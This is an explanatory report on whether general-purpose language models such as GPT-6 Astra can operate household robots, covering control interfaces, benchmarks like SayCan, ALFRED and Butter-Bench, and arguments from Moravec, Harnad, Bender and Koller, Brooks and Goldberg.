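# Whether general language models can operate a kitchen robot, and why their success is surprising

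## What it takes for a language model to operate a robot

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, one fragment at a time. Engineers have been connecting such models to robots since at least 2022, and they now use the same models that people use to write software and operate computers, including GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude from Anthropic. A model counts as general if the experimenters leave its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and give it no robot training for the task. Why a general model should be able to do household work is a harder question than whether it can do so now, because its makers built it mainly for text, images, code and computers.

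General models can already complete some household tasks, both in simulation and on real robots, but they are not yet reliable. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested on eight real robot set-ups, picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulation on 456 household and other tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 33.6 percent. The researchers had left out tasks they judged easy and most of those that a related model had solved, so the success rate would probably be higher on ordinary robot tasks.

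How well a language model operates a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on several robot bodies and found that the body and the control interface mattered as much as the choice of model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested a single model, with its weights unchanged, through different interfaces on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 9.72 percent of the time when it had to specify joint angles, 15.56 percent when it specified gripper positions, and 25.83 percent when it reviewed movements that a separate, robot-trained network proposed.

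### What the model learns in training

A language model is first trained to predict text. It receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that did come next more probable. The model thus learns P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. At sufficient scale, this training produces broad abilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, could translate and answer trivia questions without separate training for either, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the newer model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

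To add images, designers divide each picture into a grid of patches and compute a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. A network that processes these vectors together with the ones for words is a vision-language model. Its output can still be text. OpenAI's summary describes GPT-6 Astra as a "text-output model", although its training data also included images, audio and video.

A later stage, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. In coding, the score can come from running the finished program against tests. In computer use, the model receives a screenshot, issues a click or a keystroke, and receives the next screenshot. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, names pre-training (the prediction stage) and reinforcement learning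 among the sources of the model's gains, and lists computer use first among its strengths. Robot control uses the same loop of observing and acting, but the model moves a gripper instead of a cursor.

### From camera image to motor torque

A robot arm is a chain of joints, each with its own motor. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. The Franka Panda, an arm common in laboratories, has seven, and the Unitree G1 humanoid has 29. Roboticists call the working end of an arm, usually a gripper, the end-effector.

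To move sensibly, the arm needs images from cameras and measurements of joint angles and speeds from sensors in the joints. Something then has to choose a target pose, meaning a position and orientation for the end-effector. Software converts that pose into joint angles, and a controller uses the difference between the current and desired angles to calculate the torques, or turning forces, that the motors apply.

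Converting a pose to joint angles is called inverse kinematics, and it is a geometry problem. A common method, described in the documentation of the robot simulation toolkit Isaac Lab, works with small changes. Let J be the matrix that relates small changes in the joint angles to the movement of the end-effector. The joint change that produces a desired movement Δx is then Δq = J⁺Δx, where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J. Adding Δq to the current joint angles q gives the new joint targets. A controller then moves the joints toward these targets. In robosuite, another toolkit, it receives the desired configuration and outputs torques that reduce the remaining error. Neither step requires a trained network or any information about plates and stoves.

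Choosing the target does require such information, and the policy makes that choice. A policy is any rule or network that maps what the robot senses to its next action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats a policy as a conditional probability distribution. For a single step, this is π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of each possible action a given the observation o and an instruction ℓ. For an arm, the action is often seven numbers. *GeoAware-VLA* (2025) lists three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper.

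A language model fits this definition without alteration, because it produces a probability distribution over strings of text, and a command to move the gripper five centimetres to the left is a string of text. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) write the policy as (τ, a) ~ π(· | H, ℓ), where τ is the name of a software tool, a stands for the arguments the model fills in, and H is the ordered history of observations, tool calls and results. By contrast, early robot-trained models from the company Physical Intelligence chose each action from the current camera images alone, according to Understanding AI.

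A language model that receives the results of its earlier actions can use closed-loop control, which means it observes what each action did before choosing the next. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of the plate, the model can move it the rest of the way. In open-loop control, the robot runs a whole sequence of actions without checking the results, so the error goes uncorrected.

A model's harness is the software that supplies it with tools, observations and memory. GPT-6 Astra has no single success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark, because results differ between set-ups. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.48 percent, with the model naming gripper targets. Zhou and colleagues report 26.92 percent, and the comparable figure in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* is the 15.56 percent given above. The harnesses differed, but so did other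 details of the set-ups, so the harness may not explain the whole spread.

Most such figures come from simulators, programs that compute how bodies move and collide. Trials there are cheap, and a dropped plate does no damage. A simulator can also pause while the model computes, which a real kitchen cannot do. In the Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated locomotion took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting with the physics paused. Wang and colleagues ran 54 tasks with and without pauses, and GPT-6 Astra completed 23 with them and 17 without. Delays do the most harm to robots that have to balance, since they can fall while waiting for a command, unlike an arm bolted to a counter. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second,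 but the models they tested manage one every few seconds.

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the whole goal. Benchmarks often also report a score that gives partial credit and is therefore higher. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 22.48 percent and a score of 28.97 out of 100. An arm that lifts a plate but drops it beside the stove may raise the score without raising the success rate.

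### Putting the plate on the stove

Berman and colleagues used instructions such as "Put the plate on the stove" in simulated kitchen scenes with a Franka arm fixed in place. To follow this instruction, the arm has to reach the right object, align the gripper, close it firmly, carry the plate to the stove and release it in the right spot. Methods of connecting a general model to the arm differ in how much of this work they leave to the model.

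The model has the least to do when it calls skills. The harness offers ready-made routines, and the model answers with something like pick(plate) and then place(plate, stove). It chooses the routine, the object and the order, while other software produces every movement. Google's SayCan worked like this in April 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, but it had no means of moving the arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots, illustrates the work behind a skill. A path planner finds a route wide enough for the robot's body. A reaching solver then finds a place to stand and the joint angles that bring the hand to one of the grasp points marked on the object, so the model never has to work out where to hold the plate. Success with this arrangement is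 evidence that the model can plan, but only for jobs that the available skills cover.

A model can instead write a program. For the plate, the code might call a detector to locate the rim, move the gripper above it, descend, close, and try again if the gripper's sensor registers nothing. The model sets the logic and the thresholds. The running code then generates movements at whatever rate the robot needs, and the model is involved again only if it reads the results and revises the code. Zhou and colleagues object that such systems specify only high-level logic and leave exact grasp points and target poses to geometry that engineers wrote by hand. That objection is fair for programs that string together library functions, but weaker when the model writes the planner or controller itself, as the models in *Embodied First Exam* were free to do. Those models could also write a script that trains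 a new network in simulation to drive the robot. Wang and colleagues count this as a separate approach, in which the general model designs the training and the new network controls the robot.

Under supervision, the harness pairs the general model with a trained motor policy, a network trained on robot data or in simulation to produce movements. This is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. The VLA proposes the next seven numbers for the arm, and the general model accepts, edits or replaces them. The VLA provides the trained reaching and grasping, while the general model judges whether the proposed movement leads towards the plate or the bowl next to it. The gain seems to come from this checking. In the RoboDojo experiments of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the success rate was 5.83 percent when GPT-6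 Astra only handed subgoals to a VLA and let it run, slightly below the 6.91 percent that the VLA achieved alone. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time, the success rate was 25.83 percent.

In direct control, the general model chooses every movement, without a trained motor policy. Zhang and colleagues require that no learned policy sit between the language model and the robot, and that the model's weights stay unchanged. Inverse kinematics is allowed because it is only geometry. They withheld pick-and-place routines because these would solve part of the task outside the model.

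Suppose the camera shows the plate to the left of the gripper and a little below it. The model might output a movement of five centimetres left and two down, with no rotation and the gripper open. Zhou and colleagues' software adds this displacement to the measured position, p_goal = p_start + Δp, and treats rotation in a similar way. It checks the command against the joint limits, moves the arm, and returns new images along with any remaining error. The model then chooses the next movement, and a single plate can take dozens of rounds. Berman and colleagues never gave their models the coordinates of an object, so the models had to estimate distances from images and detect contact from the gripper's force sensors. Full success rates on their kitchen tasks ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent, in tests that predate GPT-6 Astra. A model can also output joint angles or torques directly, but it then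 has to handle the geometry too, and results generally get worse.

Unlike all of these arrangements, retraining on robot data changes the general model's weights. Google made RT-2, the first VLA, by further training a vision-language model called PaLM-E on more than 130,000 demonstrations, in which people had steered robots by remote control through jobs such as opening drawers and putting things in them. Given a camera image and an instruction, RT-2 produces a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which encodes a position, a rotation and an opening for the gripper. Because RT-2 learned from examples that paired camera images with the movements a robot should make, it is a trained motor policy and no longer a general model. An observer could easily mistake it for direct control, since it also takes in images and produces numbers.

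RT-2 is easy to classify because Google described the data it added. When a commercial model's maker does not publish the training set, "general" can mean only that the experimenters changed no weights and did no robot training for the task. The model may already have been trained on robot data. OpenAI says it used private datasets and material made by its vendors to train GPT-6 Astra, but it does not itemise either. These could include a robot's movements written out as numbers, which would count as text.

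## Why training on text was not expected to produce household skill

Since the 1980s, roboticists, philosophers and linguists have published several arguments that suggest a language model trained without any data on robot movements would be useless at putting a plate on a stove. Some say that text leaves out the link between words and things, while others say that it leaves out the sense of touch or recordings of robots at work. Few of them had language models on robots in mind, and some of the arguments are weaker when the model also takes in images.

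### Skills that nobody can write down

Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how reasoning programs advanced faster than programs that controlled robots. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played grandmaster-level chess if someone typed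 in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it. Moravec estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

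Moravec was writing about programs that people wrote by hand. Applying his argument to training on text requires the further premise that people cannot write down what they are not aware of knowing. *Mind Children* describes the knowledge behind perception and movement as mostly unconscious, so a cook writes "flip the omelette" and leaves out the angle of the wrist. Text should therefore contain a great deal of reasoning and very little about how to move.

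Moravec's forecast for household robots followed the same ranking. Robots that could move around and handle objects would come first, by about 2010. By 2020 they would learn from mishaps, such as banging an elbow while making Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen, and by 2030 they would rehearse the dish in simulation. Engineers would add a reasoning program only in the 2030s, because camera data was too voluminous and noisy for such programs to use directly. A general model that controls an arm reverses this order, since the reasoning program comes first and the arm has no skills of its own.

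The best reply to Moravec's paradox is that it was never tested. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that a test would need to take a fair sample of tasks and measure how hard each one is for people and for computers. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people will seem easy for computers, and vice versa. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. Narayanan concludes that the paradox offers "false comfort" about robotics, where a breakthrough could come just as suddenly.

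That is a good reason not to use the paradox as a forecast, but it does less to explain how a model could learn movement from text. The breakthrough in vision came from training networks on images, so it gives no reason to think that reading about movement would be enough to learn it.

### Words and the things they stand for

A second group of arguments concerns how symbols such as words can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read its output. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature and all the computer programs written in China would not help. A text-only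 language model trains on a similar collection of text and code.

Harnad's solution was to build up from the senses. A learner first learns to detect horses and stripes in what it sees, and attaches a name to each. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad proposed neural networks as a way to connect names to sensory input.

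This account is more favourable to today's models than the dictionary example suggests. If a modest set of words is connected to images, text can connect many other words to them indirectly. A vision-language model looks more like Harnad's solution than like the person with the dictionary. But Harnad set motor skills aside, assuming that the account of the senses would carry over to them, and a model that recognises plates could still be unable to pick one up.

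Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey, which usually concerns the world outside language. A model trained only to predict text sees the expressions but never what speakers use them to convey. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it receives.

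Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back vague praise. It has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not pick either out of a set of objects. When the same person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

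Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a concept's meaning depends on its connections to other concepts, not on being able to pick out the object. Philosophers call these connections its conceptual role. People understand "postage stamp" through its connections to payment, letters and delivery, without having considered stamps made of glass or stamps that exist only online. Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to a result from physics, where researchers could sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one.

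Piantadosi and Hill accept, though, that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept, including what a coconut looks like, which a robot would need to know to find one. They also say the missing part may be small, citing research on models' internal representations in which a few examples tied to the real world were enough to line up a model's concepts with real ones.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only models trained on form alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning if photographs or other such data accompanied the text. GPT-6 Astra did not train on text alone, so the octopus in their thought experiment is a poor comparison for it.

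Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects Piantadosi and Hill's defence even for a word as abstract as "and". In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. A household robot makes at least part of the question testable, because observers can see whether the gripper goes to the plate or to the bowl beside it, whatever the word "plate" means to the model.

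### Touch and recordings of movement

After finding the plate, the robot also has to handle it. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues that current training methods leave out what matters most for dexterity. He is criticizing companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people doing tasks, but his argument applies even more strongly to training on text.

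*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) points out that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling when engineers already had good ways to record the signals and prepare them for learning. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras preserved what the eye needs, and writing preserved language. Nobody has yet developed a comparable way to record, store or play back touch.

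Human hands rely heavily on touch. Each hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The woman in the experiment did light the match, which suggests a limit to the argument. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who notes that a robot can fold towels just by opening and closing its hands, with a precision of one to three centimetres, because it can see whether it has a grip. Lack of touch should therefore matter a great deal for lighting matches and buttoning shirts, but much less for handling a plate. Brooks also concedes that language models became fluent without the grounding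 in experience that researchers had expected them to need.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg accepts that learning from data can work and asks how long it will take to collect enough. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot takes video paired with the robot's movement commands, and the largest such dataset collected by remote control held about one year of material. That dataset took just under a year to collect, so matching the vision-language model's data at the same rate would take about 100,000 years.

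The first figure is plausible. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens of text that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. The assumption that data collection will continue at the same rate is weaker. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from its package-sorting machines, although only for a narrow range of work.

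Other researchers expect to close the gap sooner. Chelsea Finn of Stanford, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, admits that there is no equivalent of the internet for robot data, but she thinks companies can collect enough, partly because robots can also practise on their own (Brumfiel, 2025, *ChatGPT can help write an essay*). Pulkit Agrawal of MIT favours simulation, which can produce 100 days of experience in three hours. Goldberg replies that simulators work well for walking and flying but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

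The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldberg expects scale to prevail eventually, but was still stressing the shortage of data in a January 2026 interview (Goldberg and Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*). Both sides assume that movement skills have to come from movement data. If a general model can move a robot competently without such data, the shortage will matter less than either side thought.

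Matthew Johnson-Roberson of Carnegie Mellon had a different worry. He told Brumfiel that predicting the next word is a simple problem, whereas moving through space and time involves far more variables. Writing movements as text removes the difference in format, but not the difficulty of choosing the right movement. "Move left 5 cm" and "move left 7 cm" are equally good English even when only one of them would reach the plate.

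### A slow planner and a fast mover

These views fitted a division of labour that became common in robotics, which Zhang and colleagues describe using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A slow "System 2", usually a vision-language model, interprets the scene and chooses the next subgoal or writes a program. A fast "System 1", usually a trained motor policy, produces the movement. In Helix, which Figure introduced in 2025, a slow vision-language model guides a second network that runs 200 times a second.

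Language models respond slowly, which alone would justify much of this arrangement. The arguments above led to a stronger claim, that the language model would not know how to move even with unlimited time. Harnad's argument fits the arrangement less well, because he rejects as "hopelessly modular" the hope that reasoning built from the top down will meet perception built from the bottom up.

In 2024, Kwon and colleagues tested the stronger claim by having GPT-4 write out detailed paths for a gripper, with no ready-made movements and no robot training. GPT-4 still relied on separate networks to find the objects, and the test covered only 30 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was choosing its own gripper targets and outscoring all 40 trained policies on the RoboDojo leaderboard.

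### Two different surprises

It should not be very surprising that a language model knows the order of steps in a kitchen, since it can learn this from text. Recipes give steps such as heating the pan before adding the egg, appliance manuals explain which button to press, and published robot code shows how programmers break "fetch the cup" into parts. Moravec's paradox is even a reason to expect this knowledge, because planning is the sort of reasoning that people do consciously and write down.

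Producing movements of the right size for an unfamiliar robot is much more surprising. If a single camera looks straight ahead and a plate appears u pixels to the side of the image's centre, the plate's sideways distance from the camera's line of sight is X = uZ/f, where Z is its depth (how far in front of the camera it is) and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With u = 100 and f = 500, a plate at a depth of 50 centimetres is 10 centimetres to the side. If the model wrongly estimates the depth as 60 centimetres, it will aim 12 centimetres to the side, and the gripper may miss the plate.

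A model can learn this formula from textbooks, but they don't give the depth of this particular plate. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no depth measurements, so it had to work from three camera views and the arms' reported positions. A model also has to work out how "left" in the image relates to "left" for the arm, and how far the fingers extend past the wrist, both of which vary between robots. Success would be less surprising if the training data included robot movements.

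Taken together, the arguments suggest four predictions that experiments can test:

1. **A general model will fail to tie words to the objects in front of it.** Asked for the plate, it will do no better than chance at choosing between the plate and the other objects in view. This follows from Harnad's dictionary and the octopus, although both arguments are weaker for models that trained on images.

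2. **A general model will fail to produce usable distances and angles.** Even when it has identified the right object, its commands will miss by more than the gripper and the task allow. This extends Moravec's paradox to training on text.

3. **A general model will fail to correct itself from physical feedback.** After a missed grasp or an unexpected contact, new images and sensor readings will not make its next movement any better. Brooks's argument suggests this most strongly for tasks that depend on touch.

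4. **A general model will need data from each new robot.** It will fail on an unfamiliar body until someone provides demonstrations or training on that body, and a written description of the robot and its controls will not be enough. This is a strict reading of the data-gap argument, since recorded movement commands belong to a particular machine.

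## Planning a household task from ready-made skills

The first experiments with language models and household robots tested only whether a model could list the steps of a job in the right order. Other software handled all movement.

### Sensible plans that would not run

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on planning 88 everyday activities for VirtualHome, a simulated home. Its characters can perform 42 kinds of action, each written as a verb with its objects, such as "open fridge". GPT-3 had no training for the task. The prompt contained one example activity with its steps, followed by the name of the new activity.

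Ten people judged whether each plan would get the job done. They approved GPT-3's plans 78 percent of the time and human-written plans 70 percent of the time, though the people writing plans had to use a restrictive graphical editor, which probably lowered their score. But VirtualHome could run only 8 percent of GPT-3's plans.

Much of the trouble came from wording. The simulator had no action called "microwave" and no object called "chocolate milk", and it required "switch on TV" where a model might write "open TV". A plan could also fail by leaving out a step a person would take for granted, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

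Huang and colleagues added a second language model that compared each step with all 47,522 steps VirtualHome allowed and replaced it with the one closest in meaning. GPT-3 then continued from the replacement. With this change and a better-matched example in the prompt, 73 percent of the plans ran, but the judges approved only 66 percent. Some of GPT-3's steps combined several actions, so no single allowed step was equivalent, and some plans now stopped too early.

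Whether a plan runs is a poor measure by itself. The much smaller GPT-2 produced runnable plans 39 percent of the time, mostly by ignoring the new activity and repeating the example. GPT-3 also planned without information about the home, so it would have written the same steps for fetching milk whether or not there was milk in the fridge.

### SayCan's two probabilities

Google's SayCan addressed both the wording and the missing information. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a wheeled robot with one arm a list of trained skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". Software calculated the probability that the language model, PaLM, assigned to each label as the next line of the plan. Plan steps came only from this list, so the robot had a skill for each one.

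A second network, called a value function, used the robot's camera image to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed from the current state. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

SayCan multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the largest product:

chosen skill = argmaxₖ p(ℓₖ | i) · p(cₖ | s, ℓₖ)

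Here i is the instruction, ℓₖ is the label of skill k, s is the current state and cₖ is the event that the skill succeeds. The first factor represents the chance that the skill is a useful next step. If a failed skill makes no progress, the product is proportional to the chance that choosing this skill advances the task. The robot carries out the skill, and the software adds its label to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" has the highest product.

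Suppose someone asks for something to wipe the table with, and the robot is facing a counter with an apple on it but no sponge. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Skill | Probability that it helps | Probability that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
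| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.009 |

The language model gives its highest score to picking up the sponge, but the gripper would close on nothing. The value function scores driving to the table highest, which is easy but unhelpful. Multiplying the two scores puts finding a sponge first. Once a sponge is in view, the success estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.80, and that skill would probably be chosen next.

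The rule's first factor is a weak point because SayCan treats the probability PaLM gives a phrase as the probability that the action helps, and the two can differ. PaLM had trouble with requests such as one for a snack "that isn't an apple". Having PaLM write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped with such cases.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and scored planning separately from execution. A plan counted as correct if at least two of three raters agreed that the chosen skills would satisfy the instruction. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, SayCan planned correctly for 84 percent of the instructions and completed 74 percent. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. So roughly one correct plan in eight failed in the mock kitchen, and one in four in the real one.

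The gap between planning and execution was much larger when the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers. Every plan for the 21 requests was correct, but the robot completed only 33 percent of the requests because the drawer skills kept failing when chained together.

Both halves of the system contributed to its success. Without the value function, the share of instructions planned correctly in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 percent. It fell furthest, from 64 to 18 percent, on 11 instructions that depended on what the robot had already done, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. A trained motor policy given the whole instruction, without the language model, completed none of the 101 instructions. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model, FLAN, while keeping the same skills lowered the share completed from 74 to 61 percent.

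### Reporting results back to the planner

SayCan had little ability to detect failure. After the robot tried to pick up the sponge, the software added "pick up the sponge" to the plan whether or not the gripper was holding anything. The value function might detect from the next image that the sponge was still on the counter, but the plan given to the language model implied that the robot had picked it up.

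Inner Monologue, a follow-up to SayCan, added the results of the robot's actions to the model's prompt. As Ahn and colleagues describe it, this feedback could come from a success detector, a program that describes the scene, or a person. If the line after "pick up the sponge" reports a failure, trying again becomes a likely continuation. The model needs no new training for this. But a false report of success from the detector would mislead the planner, just as SayCan's unchecked list did.

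Later systems have made this loop stricter. In OpenETA, which Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) present in *ETA*, the model must receive a new observation after each call that changes the world. The full version has 44 tools, including ones that propose grasps and check for obstacles. Code as Policies, another early system, instead had the model write a program that combined several actions. Checking after each call makes mistakes easier to trace, but it takes longer because the model has to run more often.

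Chen and colleagues also tested a version with only three tools: one to look, one to mark a point in the image and one to move. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92 of 130 simulated tabletop tasks on the first attempt and 117 within five attempts. With so few tools, the model had to work out where to reach as well as plan, so the scores reflect both.

### Separating the parts of a plan

A single success rate does not show which part of the planning went wrong. Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark from 2024, splits planning into four parts. Suppose, for example, that the instruction is to put a tomato in a closed fridge.

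- **Goal interpretation** turns the instruction into conditions a computer can check: the tomato is in the fridge, and the fridge is closed.
- **Subgoal decomposition** lists the states along the way. The fridge is open, then the tomato is inside, then the fridge is closed again.
- **Action sequencing** produces the commands, such as walking to the fridge and opening it.
- **Transition modelling** states what each action requires and what it changes. Opening the fridge requires being next to it, and turns "closed" into "open".

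A plan to take milk from a closed fridge may have the right goal and still fail because it doesn't open the fridge first. *Causal-Plan-Bench*, from *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), divides planning into whether actions can run, what effects they have, how they combine and how well plans hold up under changes. On its six multiple-choice tasks, ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro averaged 40 percent and the very large Kimi K2.5 averaged 34 percent. RynnBrain1.1, a much smaller model built for robots, averaged 39 percent. General ability therefore gave the larger models little advantage on these questions, although neither was among the strongest models now available.

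Most benchmarks instead let the model act in a simulator and check the final state. ALFRED is a set of simulated household tasks, such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. ALFWorld pairs ALFRED's scenes with a text-adventure version of the same tasks. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 tasks from each. The models worked from images and used ready-made functions to search, move and handle objects. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 of the 40 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 29. Each of the three models with downloadable weights completed between 4 and 8.

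GPT-6 Astra's score for planning as a whole was higher, at 80.3 percent of 157 tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.7 percent. But 73 of those tasks were science experiments in a text-only world and 21 were VirtualHome programs, and neither kind needed images. On the remaining 63 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 33.3 percent. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can plan in a kitchen it has to see.

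VirtualHome has become much easier for language models. Only eight of the 157 tasks were solved by every model, and seven of those came from VirtualHome, where GPT-3's plans had rarely run. The progress can't be measured exactly because the newer models, unlike GPT-3, could see the simulator's responses and try again.

Failures on ALFRED are now often quite specific. In one task, a DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but met only one of three conditions because the simulator required it to be in the "BathtubBasin", a separate object inside the tub. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin. A person watching might well have accepted soap in the bathtub, so some of these failures come from the simulator's labels more than from a lack of household knowledge.

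EmbodiedBench, a benchmark of 1,128 tasks, also has a planning level. The model receives an image from the robot's point of view and answers with commands such as "PickUp" or "Open", which the robot's software can run directly, according to *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026). One of the two planning environments uses ALFRED tasks, and the other uses the Habitat simulator. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a 20 percent solve rate for the instruction "Put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge", with Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that failed. Because that model dates from 2024, the ALFRED results of Huang, Zhao and colleagues are a better guide to current models.

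Longer chores are harder even when every skill works. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed low-level control from their test, LongAct, so that only planning and memory mattered. With GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL models, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, the best results were 59 percent of goals met but only 16 percent of whole tasks completed. A drop like this is to be expected. If a chore had four independent goals and the model met each one 59 percent of the time, it would finish the chore only 0.59⁴, or about 12 percent, of the time.

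### Passing the butter

Simulated homes rarely include people who walk away. Andon Labs, which tests AI models in real-world jobs, noticed that its office robot could solve mathematics problems that no one on its staff could, but kept driving off the stairs. The company designed Butter-Bench to measure the gap between these abilities.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with no arm, so that it would not need a trained motor policy. The model could drive, turn, take photos, send messages, or give map coordinates and let navigation software find the way. Of the six tasks, one was the complete errand of fetching butter from the kitchen and delivering it, and the other five tested parts of that errand, such as working out which package contained the butter. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people operated the same robot with the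 same tools, without knowing the building's layout or the tasks in advance.

People completed 95 percent of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 percent and GPT-5 with 30 percent. There were too few attempts to rank the models reliably, but the gap between models and people is large.

Much of that gap came from dealing with people. In one task, the person waiting for the butter had left the spot marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. Every model failed this task on every attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 once announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later. The models succeeded in 10 percent of attempts at this task, compared with 67 percent for the human operators.

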